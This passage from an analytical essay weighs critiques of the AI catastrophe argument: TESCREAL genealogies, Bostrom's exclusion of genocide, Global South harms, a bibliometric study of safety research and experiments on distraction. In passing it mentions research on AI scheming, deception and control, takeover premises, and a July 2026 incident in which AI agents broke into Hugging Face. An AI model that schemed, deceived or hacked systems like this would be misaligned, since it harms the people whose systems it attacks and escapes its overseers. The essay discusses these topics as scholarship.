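One study used a language model to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, three used the vocabulary of safety to describe racial harm.

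The figure of eight is partly a result of the method. Silva and Oduro assigned every paper to exactly one main class, and their definition of AI ethics included discrimination while their definition of AI safety did not. A paper about racist behaviour in a chatbot would therefore tend to be classed as ethics. They chose the narrow definition of safety because institutions now use it, but this still lowers the count. The figure of three papers out of 254 is better evidence, because it is based on the words researchers used and does not depend on the papers being classed as safety.

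Even if all the numbers are correct, they measure what the field covers and don't show that eugenics is the reason. An ordinary division of labour would produce much the same pattern. More than half of the race-focused papers appeared at three ethics conferences, which together published only 2.5% of all the papers, and researchers may send work on race to the conferences that exist for it. To support the genealogy, Silva and Oduro would need evidence that distinguishes between the two explanations, such as safety conferences rejecting work on race, or a difference between research groups with close ties to the TESCREAL movements and those without.

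### When origins bear on truth

The reading list on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), includes an article about how eugenics shaped statistics. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed correlation and regression. Epidemiologists now use those methods to measure racial inequalities in health, and Silva and Oduro support their case with percentages and counts. If a eugenic origin made an idea false, it would undermine all of this work.

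Galton's methods survive because people can check them without trusting him. A reader can likewise work through the dispute between Müller, Cannon and Häggström without knowing anything about their lives. Origins matter much more when we cannot check a claim and have to rely on someone's word. If that person would have made the claim even if it were false, their word is no evidence for it.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, which is odds of 1 to 9. An expert then tells her that it will. She believes such experts are three times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. She multiplies the odds by 3, giving 3 to 9, or 25%. A critic then shows her that the expert would have said it in any case, because everyone in his circle does. The ratio falls to 1, and Ana goes back to 10%. She doesn't go to zero,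 because the critic hasn't shown that the expert is wrong.

The same calculation covers other things that a critic might show her:

| What Ana believes about the testimony | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One expert is a fair guide | 3 | 25% |
| The expert is a weak guide | 1.5 | 14% |
| The expert would say it either way | 1 | 10% |
| The expert is more likely to say it when it is false | 0.5 | 5% |
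| Three fair guides reached the view independently | 27 | 75% |
| Three fair guides all took the view from one source | 3 | 25% |

A genealogy is most useful in cases like the last two rows, where Ana's estimate falls from 75% to 25% once she learns that what she took for three independent opinions was really one. This can happen without anyone being dishonest or stupid. Torres makes a claim of this kind in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, tracing both AI enthusiasts and the people who fear AI to common origins. Carlsmith admits that he mostly discusses AI risk with friends who already worry about it, which also suggests that their opinions are not fully independent. A reader who has been impressed by the number of clever people who fear AI should probably be less impressed after reading Torres.

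To bring Ana below 10%, a critic would have to show that people give such warnings more often when there is no danger than when there is. The long record of failed prophecies may seem to show this, and *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, by an undergraduate student of philosophy and religion, argues along these lines. The student is 95% confident that predictions of apocalyptic AI resemble religious ones and that the resemblance should make the AI predictions less credible to some degree, but is unsure by how much.

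The student's better evidence is about track records. One assessment of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000 found that all of them correctly projected warming and 10 matched the observed rate. AI researchers, by contrast, have a history of promising too much. A British government report in 1973 recorded widespread disappointment with the field, and Japan's Fifth Generation Project, launched in 1981 with $850 million of public money, ended in 1992 having achieved little. The philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 10%, relies partly on a survey of AI researchers. Their poor record is a fair reason to give that survey less weight.

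The failed promises about how soon AI would become capable are a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because a field can be wrong about dates and right about what would happen afterwards. The student also points out that nobody can ever look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction that anyone can review has failed, however well founded it was. The complaint that fears about AI rest on no data has been weaker since the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, although that incident bears more on planning and misalignment than on extinction. The student concludes that climate change should rank above AI, and that AI is still "a very real risk to humanity".

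Ana can also use a genealogy to question her own 10%, which may have come from the same circle as the expert. If it did, going back to 10% would not return her to a neutral starting point. But a genealogy cannot give her a better number, so she has to look at the premises to find one.

### Origins and values

Premises about values are more vulnerable to this kind of criticism than premises about machines, because experiments can correct a mistaken belief about what an AI system will do but can't show that someone has the wrong idea of a good future. Ideas about a good future also often pass from teachers to students without anyone arguing for them.

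Bostrom's early definition of existential risk is an example. According to *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a critical overview of speculation about AI, Bostrom's 2002 essay counted a failure to reach technological maturity, or to spread beyond Earth, as an existential risk. On that definition, a peaceful and fair world that stopped developing new technology would belong in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. Readers who share transhumanist hopes might not notice anything odd about this, but knowing where the definition came from gives them a reason to look for the questionable value in premise 6.

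Dejan Grba, a Serbian artist and scholar, also moves from the argument's origins to its premises. He traces speculation about AI to science fiction, religion and commercial interest, then objects that software designed for a fixed goal would have no reason to adopt domination as its "ultimate purpose". This doesn't refute the premise, because instrumental convergence concerns power only as a means to other goals. His stronger objection is that Bostrom treats the possibility of superintelligence as obvious and doesn't explain how it would first come about.

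### Brennan's reply, and the question of authority

Brennan accepts part of the TESCREAL thesis. Yudkowsky thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cost lives. Yet they share assumptions that outsiders may not notice, such as that human minds are not special and that our descendants should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about almost everything except liberal democracy. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all, when an effective altruist can worry about AI and reject transhumanism.

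Brennan's reply to the charge about longtermism is more important for the catastrophe argument. Torres claims that longtermists regard the non-birth of trillions of future people as worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, and that this could justify harming people today. Brennan answers that people who fear AI generally think the danger is near and not tiny. Anyone who believes that AI might kill everyone within 30 years has enough reason to act without counting future people. Brennan offers no survey of what such people believe, but the reasoning holds. A person can reject longtermism and still accept all six premises of the catastrophe argument.

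In Brennan's view, the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about "factual matters". Longtermists put AI ahead of climate change because they think it more likely to cause extinction, and they would campaign to ban aeroplanes if their estimates were different. Yet near the end of the essay, Brennan says the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like". These statements cannot both be right. Brennan also concludes that the critique comes from "a complete rejection of technological progress", which explains Torres's position by its origins. That explanation may be accurate, but it has no more bearing on whether Torres is right about longtermism than Huxley's eugenics has on whether AI is dangerous.

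Torres, the best-known genealogical critic of existential risk, also expects a disaster. Brennan quotes passages in which Torres writes that, with technology developing at its present rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if", and supports a moratorium on AI research that might be permanent. Torres objects to the ideology of the people giving the warnings and to the future they want to protect.

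Brennan complains in closing that none of this helps us judge how likely dangerous AI is. The critics can answer that they were asking something different. DAIR asks on its page how AGI became a dominant goal and what motivates people to build it. The page also links to a report on what DAIR calls a "$665 million TESCREAL donation" from a single cryptocurrency tycoon to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that pushes for strict safety rules on AI. Silva and Oduro add that AI companies wrote their own rules, without public deliberation, about which dangers would make them hold back a model. On this reading, the genealogy is a criticism of who has the money and the authority to decide, and a person could accept it along with every premise of the catastrophe argument.

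This is a good defence of part of what the critics write. It fits Gebru and Torres's question about AGI better than it fits Ali, who does want politics to settle whether apocalyptic AI is plausible. It also doesn't fit well with the teaser on DAIR's page for another article by Torres, which advises readers to "look under the hood" whenever someone talks about existential risk from AGI. Readers who take that advice will learn something about the speaker that should affect how far they trust the speaker's estimates.

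A large donor can increase the number of people who publish warnings about AI without increasing the number who would have reached the same view unpaid. A legislator who judges expert agreement by the number of people giving warnings will then overestimate it. Companies that pay for reassurance can have the same effect in the other direction. It is worth asking whether any group that advises on AI would have kept its funding if it had found the risk to be small, which the size of a gift does not show.

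## Critics who ask whose catastrophe counts

People who advise governments on AI also influence which events governments treat as catastrophes. Several critics argue that the usual definition of catastrophe covers disasters that would reach everyone, including the people who wrote the definition, but leaves out disasters that particular peoples have already suffered or are suffering now. This objection is about what the catastrophe argument claims, whereas a genealogy is about who makes it. The objection applies mostly to premise 6, about the size of the loss to humanity.

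### Genocide in Bostrom's typology

In a 2002 essay, Bostrom sorted disasters by how many people they affect and whether recovery is possible. He counted a disaster as existential only if it was both global and terminal, ending in human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. World wars and epidemics do not qualify because humanity recovers from them. Bostrom called such events tragic for the people affected, but "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" for humankind as a whole. Genocide does not qualify either, because he classed it as terminal but local. His example was the destruction of several Native American nations.

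Schuster and Woods, two humanities scholars, criticize this scheme in *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*. They call Bostrom's threshold callous and too high to be useful, since no event in recorded history has met it and nobody would survive to confirm one that did. The complaint about usefulness is weak, because any term for the permanent end of humanity must exclude events that people have lived through.

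Their better argument uses Bostrom's definition against him. People who commit genocide want to change humanity permanently by eliminating some ways of being human, and Schuster and Woods think this already fits his clause about a permanent loss of potential. They quote the Ojibwe writer Winona LaDuke, who says that more than 2,000 Indigenous nations have disappeared from the Western Hemisphere. A defender of Bostrom can reply that the clause requires a drastic loss to the species, and that losing one people among thousands is not drastic on that scale. But this reply needs a way to measure potential, and Bostrom measured it largely by technological progress. Someone who measured potential by the variety of languages, laws and ways of life would judge the same events differently.

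Calling a genocide local does not in itself rank it below anything else, and by using the word "terminal" Bostrom concedes that the end was total for those nations. The classification becomes a problem when people use it as a list of priorities. In 2013, Bostrom complained that scholars neglected human extinction in favour of less important subjects, after a search of the SCOPUS database found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020 and found 100 papers on human extinction, 2,103 on dung beetles and 7,166 on genocide. They accuse researchers on existential risk of ignoring the work on genocide. But when they searched JSTOR, a database mainly for the humanities and social sciences, they found more results for human extinction than for genocide, so the counts are poor evidence of which subject scholars neglect. The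 accusation doesn't depend on the counts, since a reader can check whom Bostrom cites.

Schuster and Woods also quote the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what other people dread from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, economic crash and forced relocation. Many of them see themselves as living after an apocalypse. A field that studies collapse and recovery is missing evidence if it leaves out these cases, although the cases do not make an AI takeover more or less likely.

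One of Schuster and Woods's doubts does concern the technology. Bostrom argued that humanity may have only one chance to get a very powerful technology right, and they reply that this assumes a finished AI or weapon that starts working almost overnight. That is a fair objection to any version of the catastrophe argument that depends on a sudden leap, but Carlsmith's version doesn't depend on one. He expected smaller failures to come first.

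### Singh and Vale on the Global South

While Schuster and Woods write mostly about the past, Singh and Vale write about harms they think AI is causing now in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*. They were doctoral students in Edinburgh and Leiden when the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published their essay. They summarise Bostrom's story of misalignment without disputing it. They claim that people in the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, most of them former colonies) already face risks from AI "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance".

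They start from the idea that the danger of a hazard depends partly on how exposed people are to it and how well they can cope. A shock that a rich country absorbs can destroy a community with no safety net. They apply this idea to three kinds of harm:

- Their military example is weapons that act with some autonomy. They write that Israel and the United States have used such weapons in the Middle East and Africa, and they cite a United Nations report on their use against retreating forces in Libya. They also cite civilian deaths recorded since 2012, but their source for that date is a report on drones, which people usually flew by remote control.
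- Their economic example is the loss of outsourced work, such as call-centre jobs in the Philippines. One commercial estimate in 2021 had chatbots in use almost 25% of the time, up from less than 10% before the pandemic.
- Their environmental examples are mining for the materials that AI needs and the dumping of electronic waste in countries with weak regulation.

The claim about magnitude and the claim about moral significance need separate arguments. Extinction would kill eight billion people, and Singh and Vale give no death toll for any of their three harms, so they have not shown that the magnitudes are equal. A person can still reasonably hold that harm known governments and companies are doing now matters as much morally as a larger harm that may never happen. But Singh and Vale spend most of the essay on the facts and give little argument for this weighting.

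Singh and Vale make a stronger point with one of Bostrom's own categories. His list of existential risks includes "flawed realisation", a future in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". They propose that this should cover a world that escapes a hostile superintelligence, or even builds a benevolent one, in ways that cause ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable peoples.

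Whether it does depends on the word "irremediably". A country can in principle retrain its call-centre workers, clean up a waste dump or help to ban a weapon, so the harms in the essay are not obviously permanent. But if the misery could never end, because the people suffering it had lost every means of bargaining or revolt, it would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition even if no machine had ever disobeyed anyone. In that respect it would resemble the future that Ali fears.

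Singh and Vale go too far when they reduce the loss Bostrom fears to losing the ability to keep accumulating capital. That may fit part of what he means by technological maturity, but his definition of existential risk also covers the death of everyone.

### Catastrophes that build up

Singh and Vale complain that people usually imagine existential risks as "one-hit knock-outs". The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a similar point in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She calls the conventional view decisive because it expects a sudden, overwhelming event, and she quotes Ord's description of a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Her alternative is the accumulative view, in which smaller harms, usually treated as ethical or social problems, build up until they cross a critical threshold.

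A country could survive faked videos that destroy trust in elections, automation that cuts tax revenue, or a power grid that runs on software few people understand. With all three problems, it might collapse after a cyberattack it would once have withstood, and the same could happen to many countries at once. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles, is a closely related idea.

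Two years earlier, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) made the related argument that present AI can magnify other existential risks. To use made-up figures, if false information spread by AI raised the chance of a pandemic killing everyone from 1% to 1.1%, the increase would amount to eight million expected deaths.

Both proposals give safety writers a reason to care about present harms, but a different one from Singh and Vale's. For Singh and Vale, losing a job in Manila matters whether or not it helps to end civilisation. On the accumulative view, a harm that never contributes to crossing the threshold is not an existential risk, however cruel it is. Schuster and Woods's objection about genocide also applies to this view, because local catastrophes could go on indefinitely without adding up to a global one. The accumulative view also needs evidence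 of where the threshold lies, which is hard to get before a society has crossed it.

### What safety researchers publish

Silva and Oduro examined published research to see whether the AI safety field leaves out some people's disasters, which is partly a factual question. They argue that the field's definition of safety determines whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts only as bias, and that this definition protects what Wynter called Man. They counted only eight safety papers that mentioned race, but how much this and their other figures prove depends on how they obtained them.

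In the first stage, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read the titles and abstracts of the 69,290 papers, which came from conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. It classified each paper as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro told it to keep doubtful papers, because the second stage could remove papers kept by mistake but could not recover dropped ones. This left 8,374 papers on ethics or safety.

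In the second stage, another version of the model read those abstracts and scored how central the ethical or safety concern was, from 1 for a side remark to 3 for the main aim. Silva and Oduro discarded the papers that scored 1, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. The model also recorded each paper's topic, methods and evidence, and whether the abstract mentioned harm to people. Before it coded a paper for race, it had to quote the phrase that showed how the abstract treated race.

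To check the labels, Silva and Oduro gave samples to a second model, Gemma 4, including all 254 papers that focused on race. Two raters can agree often merely because almost every paper gets the same label, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means they always agree. The models agreed 98% of the time on which papers to keep in the first stage, with a kappa of 0.89. Kappa was 0.91 for whether an abstract named Black communities. The models agreed 85% of the time on whether the concern was central enough, but kappa was only 0.46 because chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. The total of 2,182 safety papers is therefore less certain than the labels for race.

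One of the two authors then settled the 131 cases in which the models disagreed, siding with the original label in 96 of them (73%). Because only one person reviewed these cases, Silva and Oduro could not measure agreement between human readers, and that person was not independent of the study. The check also misses papers that both models got wrong.

The study covers only abstracts, which show what researchers choose to emphasize, so it misses any paper that discusses race only in its main text. A coding rule causes a bigger problem. Silva and Oduro report that 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, and conclude that a field claiming to save everyone rarely addresses the public. But they told the model not to count catastrophic risk by itself as harm to people. An abstract warning that AI might kill everyone would be coded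 as mentioning no harm to people unless it also named a social harm. The 11% is good evidence that safety abstracts seldom describe social harms, but it can't show that safety researchers ignore harm to the public.

The findings on methods are more useful. About 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, about 1% studied people, and 0.8% used evidence from systems already in use. All 77 papers that named Black or African-diaspora communities were in the ethics class, and 21% of them used evidence from human participants. Researchers who only test models against benchmarks are likely to miss harms that appear when people use the systems. Several papers in the collection found that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English. Their abstracts described this as an ethical problem, although a common safety measure had caused it.

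The narrow definition of safety tends to keep race out, but it ought to let catastrophe in, since it covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. Yet Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers on the subjects they regard as catastrophic, and they call this surprising. Fourteen were about scheming and deception by AI systems, eleven about tests for dangerous capabilities, two about control and one about biological risk. The total grows quickly with a broader idea of which work concerns catastrophe:

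| What counts as work on catastrophe | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk | 28 | 1.3% |
| All of these, plus scalable oversight and agent foundations | 178 | 8.2% |
| All of these, plus alignment training | 576 | 26.4% |
| All of these, plus interpretability | 1,337 | 61.3% |

Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, which is close to the core of premise 4. Agent foundations is theoretical work on how agents reason and behave. Both seem to belong in the count, so 178 is a fairer minimum than 28. Alignment training and interpretability (the study of how models work internally) are harder to place, because they are useful for ordinary products as well as for addressing worries about takeover. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that two teams can run much the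 same experiments and only one may present the results as a contribution to future safety.

Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers might well publish tests for dangerous capabilities.

Even so, the figures are evidence against catastrophe dominating research at these conferences. The collection contains nine times as many papers focused on race as papers in the narrow catastrophic group, and the race papers also outnumber the 178 in the wider group. Some of the field's critics assume that catastrophe does dominate, perhaps because public statements about extinction get far more attention than papers on interpretability.

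Company policy fits the critics' claim better. Silva and Oduro report that companies' rules for when to add safeguards or hold back a model concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most contain no trigger for racial discrimination. The two exceptions they found are NVIDIA, which sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee, and Cohere, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Because these rules help decide whose injury can stop a release, they are more direct evidence of whose catastrophe counts than abstracts are, though a company could answer that the law already forbids discrimination.

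Expert opinion is more spread out. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three AI risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Even the top risk received only about twice the 12.5% that random choices would have given it. The five-year horizon may have lowered the votes for dangers that experts expect later.

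### A sum about priorities

Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, answered a question about present harms by saying that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro quote this as an example of the reasoning they oppose. The remark is true of any cause of extinction, however unlikely, so it can't show that AI deserves priority without an estimate of how likely AI is to cause extinction.

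If AI had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths. That figure includes no future people, so it does not depend on the posthuman future that, in Schuster and Woods's view, existential risk researchers treat as an obligation.

A hypothetical present harm that kills a million people a year for 30 years would cause 30 million deaths. The extinction risk is larger in expected deaths if its probability exceeds 0.375%, which is 30 million divided by 8 billion. Critics have several objections to such comparisons.

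Schuster and Woods note that Bostrom ranked his sudden extinction scenarios from most to least probable without giving figures, and they argue that writers on existential risk use talk of probability to prompt speculation instead of doing real calculations. The objection is strong because which harm ranks first depends so heavily on the estimate. If the probability of extinction is 0.01% instead of 1%, expected deaths fall from 80 million to 800,000, far below the 30 million from the present harm, and nobody has a reliable way to tell 1% from 0.01%. Carlsmith's own estimates varied widely, and they were for loss of power, not extinction. But even someone who refuses to name a probability is acting as if the chance of extinction were below 0.375% if they put the present harm first on the basis of expected deaths.

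Even a correct calculation of the danger's size does not show how much a particular grant would reduce it, so a smaller harm that money reliably prevents could still take priority.

Schuster and Woods criticise a graph of world population that Bostrom published in 2013, on which, he remarked, the Spanish flu, two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register". They object that he turned humanity into a data point and treated its survival as proof that these events were not existential. In a sum of expected deaths, the destruction of a people of 10,000 counts the same as 10,000 unconnected deaths around the world. Anyone who thinks the end of a people is a loss beyond the deaths of its members will find the sum incomplete. But that loss must then be counted for extinction too, which would end every people at once.

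The hardest objection to answer by adding up expected deaths concerns responsibility. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a paper on AI and the Global South, questions whether existential risk is the most important risk, without dismissing it. It repeats an earlier charge that wealthy parties in the North are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". On this view, people who cause a harm have duties that a calculation cannot cancel. If a company's discarded hardware poisons a village, the company cannot excuse itself by saying that its safety team prevents a larger number of expected deaths. This gives the company a reason to clean up the village first, but it doesn't settle whether a donor who has poisoned nobody should give money to the village or to AI safety.

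### Does fear of catastrophe distract people?

Whether catastrophe deserves priority and whether talk about it takes attention from present harms are separate questions, and critics may be right about one and wrong about the other. The best-known version of the distraction claim is in a 2023 *Nature* editorial, which said that "[f]earmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial). Singh and Vale also end by claiming that distant AI apocalypses distract from the hazards that people in the South experience. They cite the idea that some risks attract more interest because they are sudden, technological and easy to picture.

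Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restate the claim as an argument with two premises. One is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation.
- Companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their proposals on future AI.

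The other premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from the real harms of AI today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so Swoboda and colleagues test the premises. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from those harms.

Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They accept that executives are prominent in policy debates, but point out that executives in other industries have long had influence too, and usually played down risks, as tobacco companies did. As evidence that AI companies worry about present failures, they mention that Google suspended Gemini's image generator after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. They also note that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California,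 signed several bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, removing biased material from training data might be a priority for someone worried about present harms and useless to someone worried about extinction. But they find the claim of significant distraction largely unsupported, since attention and money are not always in fixed supply. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and that is a reason to check whether the examples are representative.

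Some of the examples are out of date. In September 2025, Newsom signed a law on the most advanced AI models, and Silva and Oduro cite it and a New York law from the same year as evidence that policy has moved towards catastrophic risk. Nearly all the evidence also comes from the United States and Britain. Singh and Vale complain that research agendas set in the North leave problems of the South unstudied, and a Californian governor's decisions can neither confirm nor refute that. Swoboda and colleagues also take "existential risk" to mean mainly extinction, so they do not consider the flawed futures that Singh and Vale describe.

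Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. All participants then rated, among other things, how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were and how serious they would be.

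The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised the perceived ability of AI to cause such a disaster by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised the perceived ability of AI to cause them by 0.18. Every group in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

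One result from the second experiment supported the critics. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and testing so many makes a few false positives likely. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the larger third experiment, the ratings changed slightly in the other direction, but the change was compatible with chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, a more cautious claim than their paper's title makes.

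The experiments measured what people thought after reading a few headlines, so they could not detect the effect of years of news coverage. The participants were ordinary readers, who do not allocate research grants, and none were from the Global South. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as human, takes the findings as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether distraction occurs in funding, regulation and the choice of experts.

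In Silva and Oduro's counts, safety's share of papers grew thirteenfold while ethics kept a share of between 5% and 7%, and the number of race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025. Safety's growth does not seem to have shrunk ethics research at these conferences, though ethics might have grown faster without it. A better test would examine whether funders who took up catastrophic risk cut their grants for work on present harms or used new money.

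### Proposals for a wider field

Some safety researchers think the field should stop separating the two kinds of harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini contrast their inclusive definition of AI safety with what they call the Catastrophic Conception, on which the field exists to prevent disasters from future systems. They argue that the Catastrophic Conception would make people less safe because it automatically gives some useful research lower priority, keeps some experts out of political discussions, and lets companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

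These critics expect the objection that work on catastrophe would lose out in a wider field. They answer that it would lose only its automatic priority, because funders would judge each project by how much harm it was likely to prevent. Work on catastrophe would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it would not. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and they want AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

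Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reach a similar position from their review of the field. They warn that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who approach safety from other directions, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the catastrophe argument against safety measures in general. They propose treating AI safety as a continuation of older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and other technology. They still want research on existential risk to continue.

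These proposals meet part of the critics' complaint. Researchers in the wider field would have no reason to treat a medical algorithm's failure for Black patients as outside their subject. But if they rank projects by the harm prevented, they will have to make calculations like the one about 80 million deaths, and critics who reject such calculations will still object. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also accept that much work on power, legitimacy and justice for people already harmed falls outside even their wide definition, because its main aim is not to reduce harm. Much of what Singh and Vale and Silva and Oduro ask for is work of that kind.

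Silva and Oduro warn against using their results to argue for absorbing research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms". If the small ethics conferences that publish most of the research on race merged into larger ones run by safety researchers, people who study racial harm might gain a bigger audience but lose control over what counts as good evidence of that harm.

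## Critics who address intelligence, goals and control

Silva and Oduro write about who studies AI and who sets its rules. Other decolonial writers, and some allies in feminist and African thought, write about the systems themselves, discussing what intelligence is, which goals a machine should have, and whether people should try to be its masters. Premises 1 to 5 deal with the same subjects, so these writers' work is the most likely place to find a decolonial critique that denies a premise.

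### Intelligence as a single scale

The objection to the concept of intelligence is partly historical. Europeans who ranked peoples by their supposed rationality were in effect placing all minds on one scale, and Gebru and Torres connect that practice with eugenics and IQ. Citing Stephen Cave, Varshney (2023) argues in *Decolonial AI Alignment* that the term "artificial intelligence" itself reflects hierarchies such as man over nature, patriarchy, colonialism and racism. On this view, anyone who warns of machines "smarter than us" is placing machines on a scale that colonisers created to rank people.

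Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart explain in *Unsocial Intelligence* what is wrong with the ladder, though they draw mainly on feminist and social-science scholarship. They concentrate on *g*, or general intelligence, a hidden quantity meant to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists infer *g* by factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could produce the correlations between test scores. If *g* is all that two tests have in common, then

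correlation between the tests = (effect of *g* on test 1) × (effect of *g* on test 2)

where each effect is a number between 0 and 1. Effects of 0.8 and 0.7 would give a correlation of 0.56. But a correlation of 0.56 doesn't prove that *g* exists, because both tests might simply reward the same schooling, which a colonial government may have given to only some children. Critics also call the tests circular, since psychologists check them against other intelligence tests, and racist, since teachers' expectations and the fear of confirming a stereotype affect some groups' scores more than others'. Some AI researchers have looked for *g* in machines by running factor analysis on experimental results, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say the same doubts apply there.

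Carlsmith's Premise 1 requires only a good planner that excels at some tasks that bring real power, which is much less than *g*. Suppose two planners are scored out of 100 on translation, essays, mathematics, chess and hacking. The first scores 20 on hacking and 95 on everything else, for an average of 80. The second scores 100 on hacking and 40 on everything else, for an average of 52. The first is more "intelligent" on a single scale, but the second could break into a bank's computers. A single scale would be a poor guide to this danger even if there were nothing objectionable in its history.

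Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on the scale either. *Unsocial Intelligence* notes that he denies that a machine would need general intelligence to match or surpass people, and that he compares machines with humanity's combined abilities as well as with individuals.

The three critics also argue that "intelligence" is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "healthy". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most "economically valuable work", which implies that other work is worth less. This is a fair objection to a company that promises AGI will benefit everyone, but it does little to weaken premise 1, because breaking into a bank brings power whether or not anyone admires the skill.

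In *AI and the Epistemologies of the South* (2024), Boaventura de Sousa Santos of the University of Coimbra in Portugal calls for recognition of kinds of knowledge that grew out of struggles against capitalism, colonialism and patriarchy. He says that he needs science to go to the moon but Indigenous knowledge to know the biodiversity of a rain forest. In his view, AI developers take one kind of knowledge to an extreme and dismiss whatever they cannot put in technical terms. If he is right, a machine could surpass every scientist and still know little about the forest. But breaking into a computer network, like going to the moon, depends mainly on technical knowledge, so this gap in the machine's knowledge would offer little protection.

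The single scale does matter when a writer infers one ability from another. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were good at hacking, but expecting similar systems to soon be good at persuading voters or running factories requires a further assumption. The expectation is reasonable if abilities tend to improve together. If they don't, each ability needs its own evidence. The joint improvement need not come from a hidden *g*, since larger training runs that improved every skill at once would be enough.

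### Intelligence and the choice of goals

Premise 2 depends more heavily on what intelligence means. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the name "instrumentality thesis" for the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has, and in a footnote they identify it with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They object that researchers chose this view when others were available, such as the view that intelligence also includes working out which goals are worth pursuing. A machine with that ability could question the goals its designers gave it and perhaps refuse them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask whether we want completely subservient machines or machines that help us decide what matters.

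This is close to what Müller and Cannon say about general intelligence, and the same reply applies. Häggström argued that the case for existential risk needs only instrumental intelligence. If a machine counted as intelligent only when it chose its goals well, safety writers could say they fear very effective machines that are not intelligent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also seem to accept that such machines are possible, because they warn that the instrumental view prepares the ground for agents that optimise their designers' goals and cannot question those goals.

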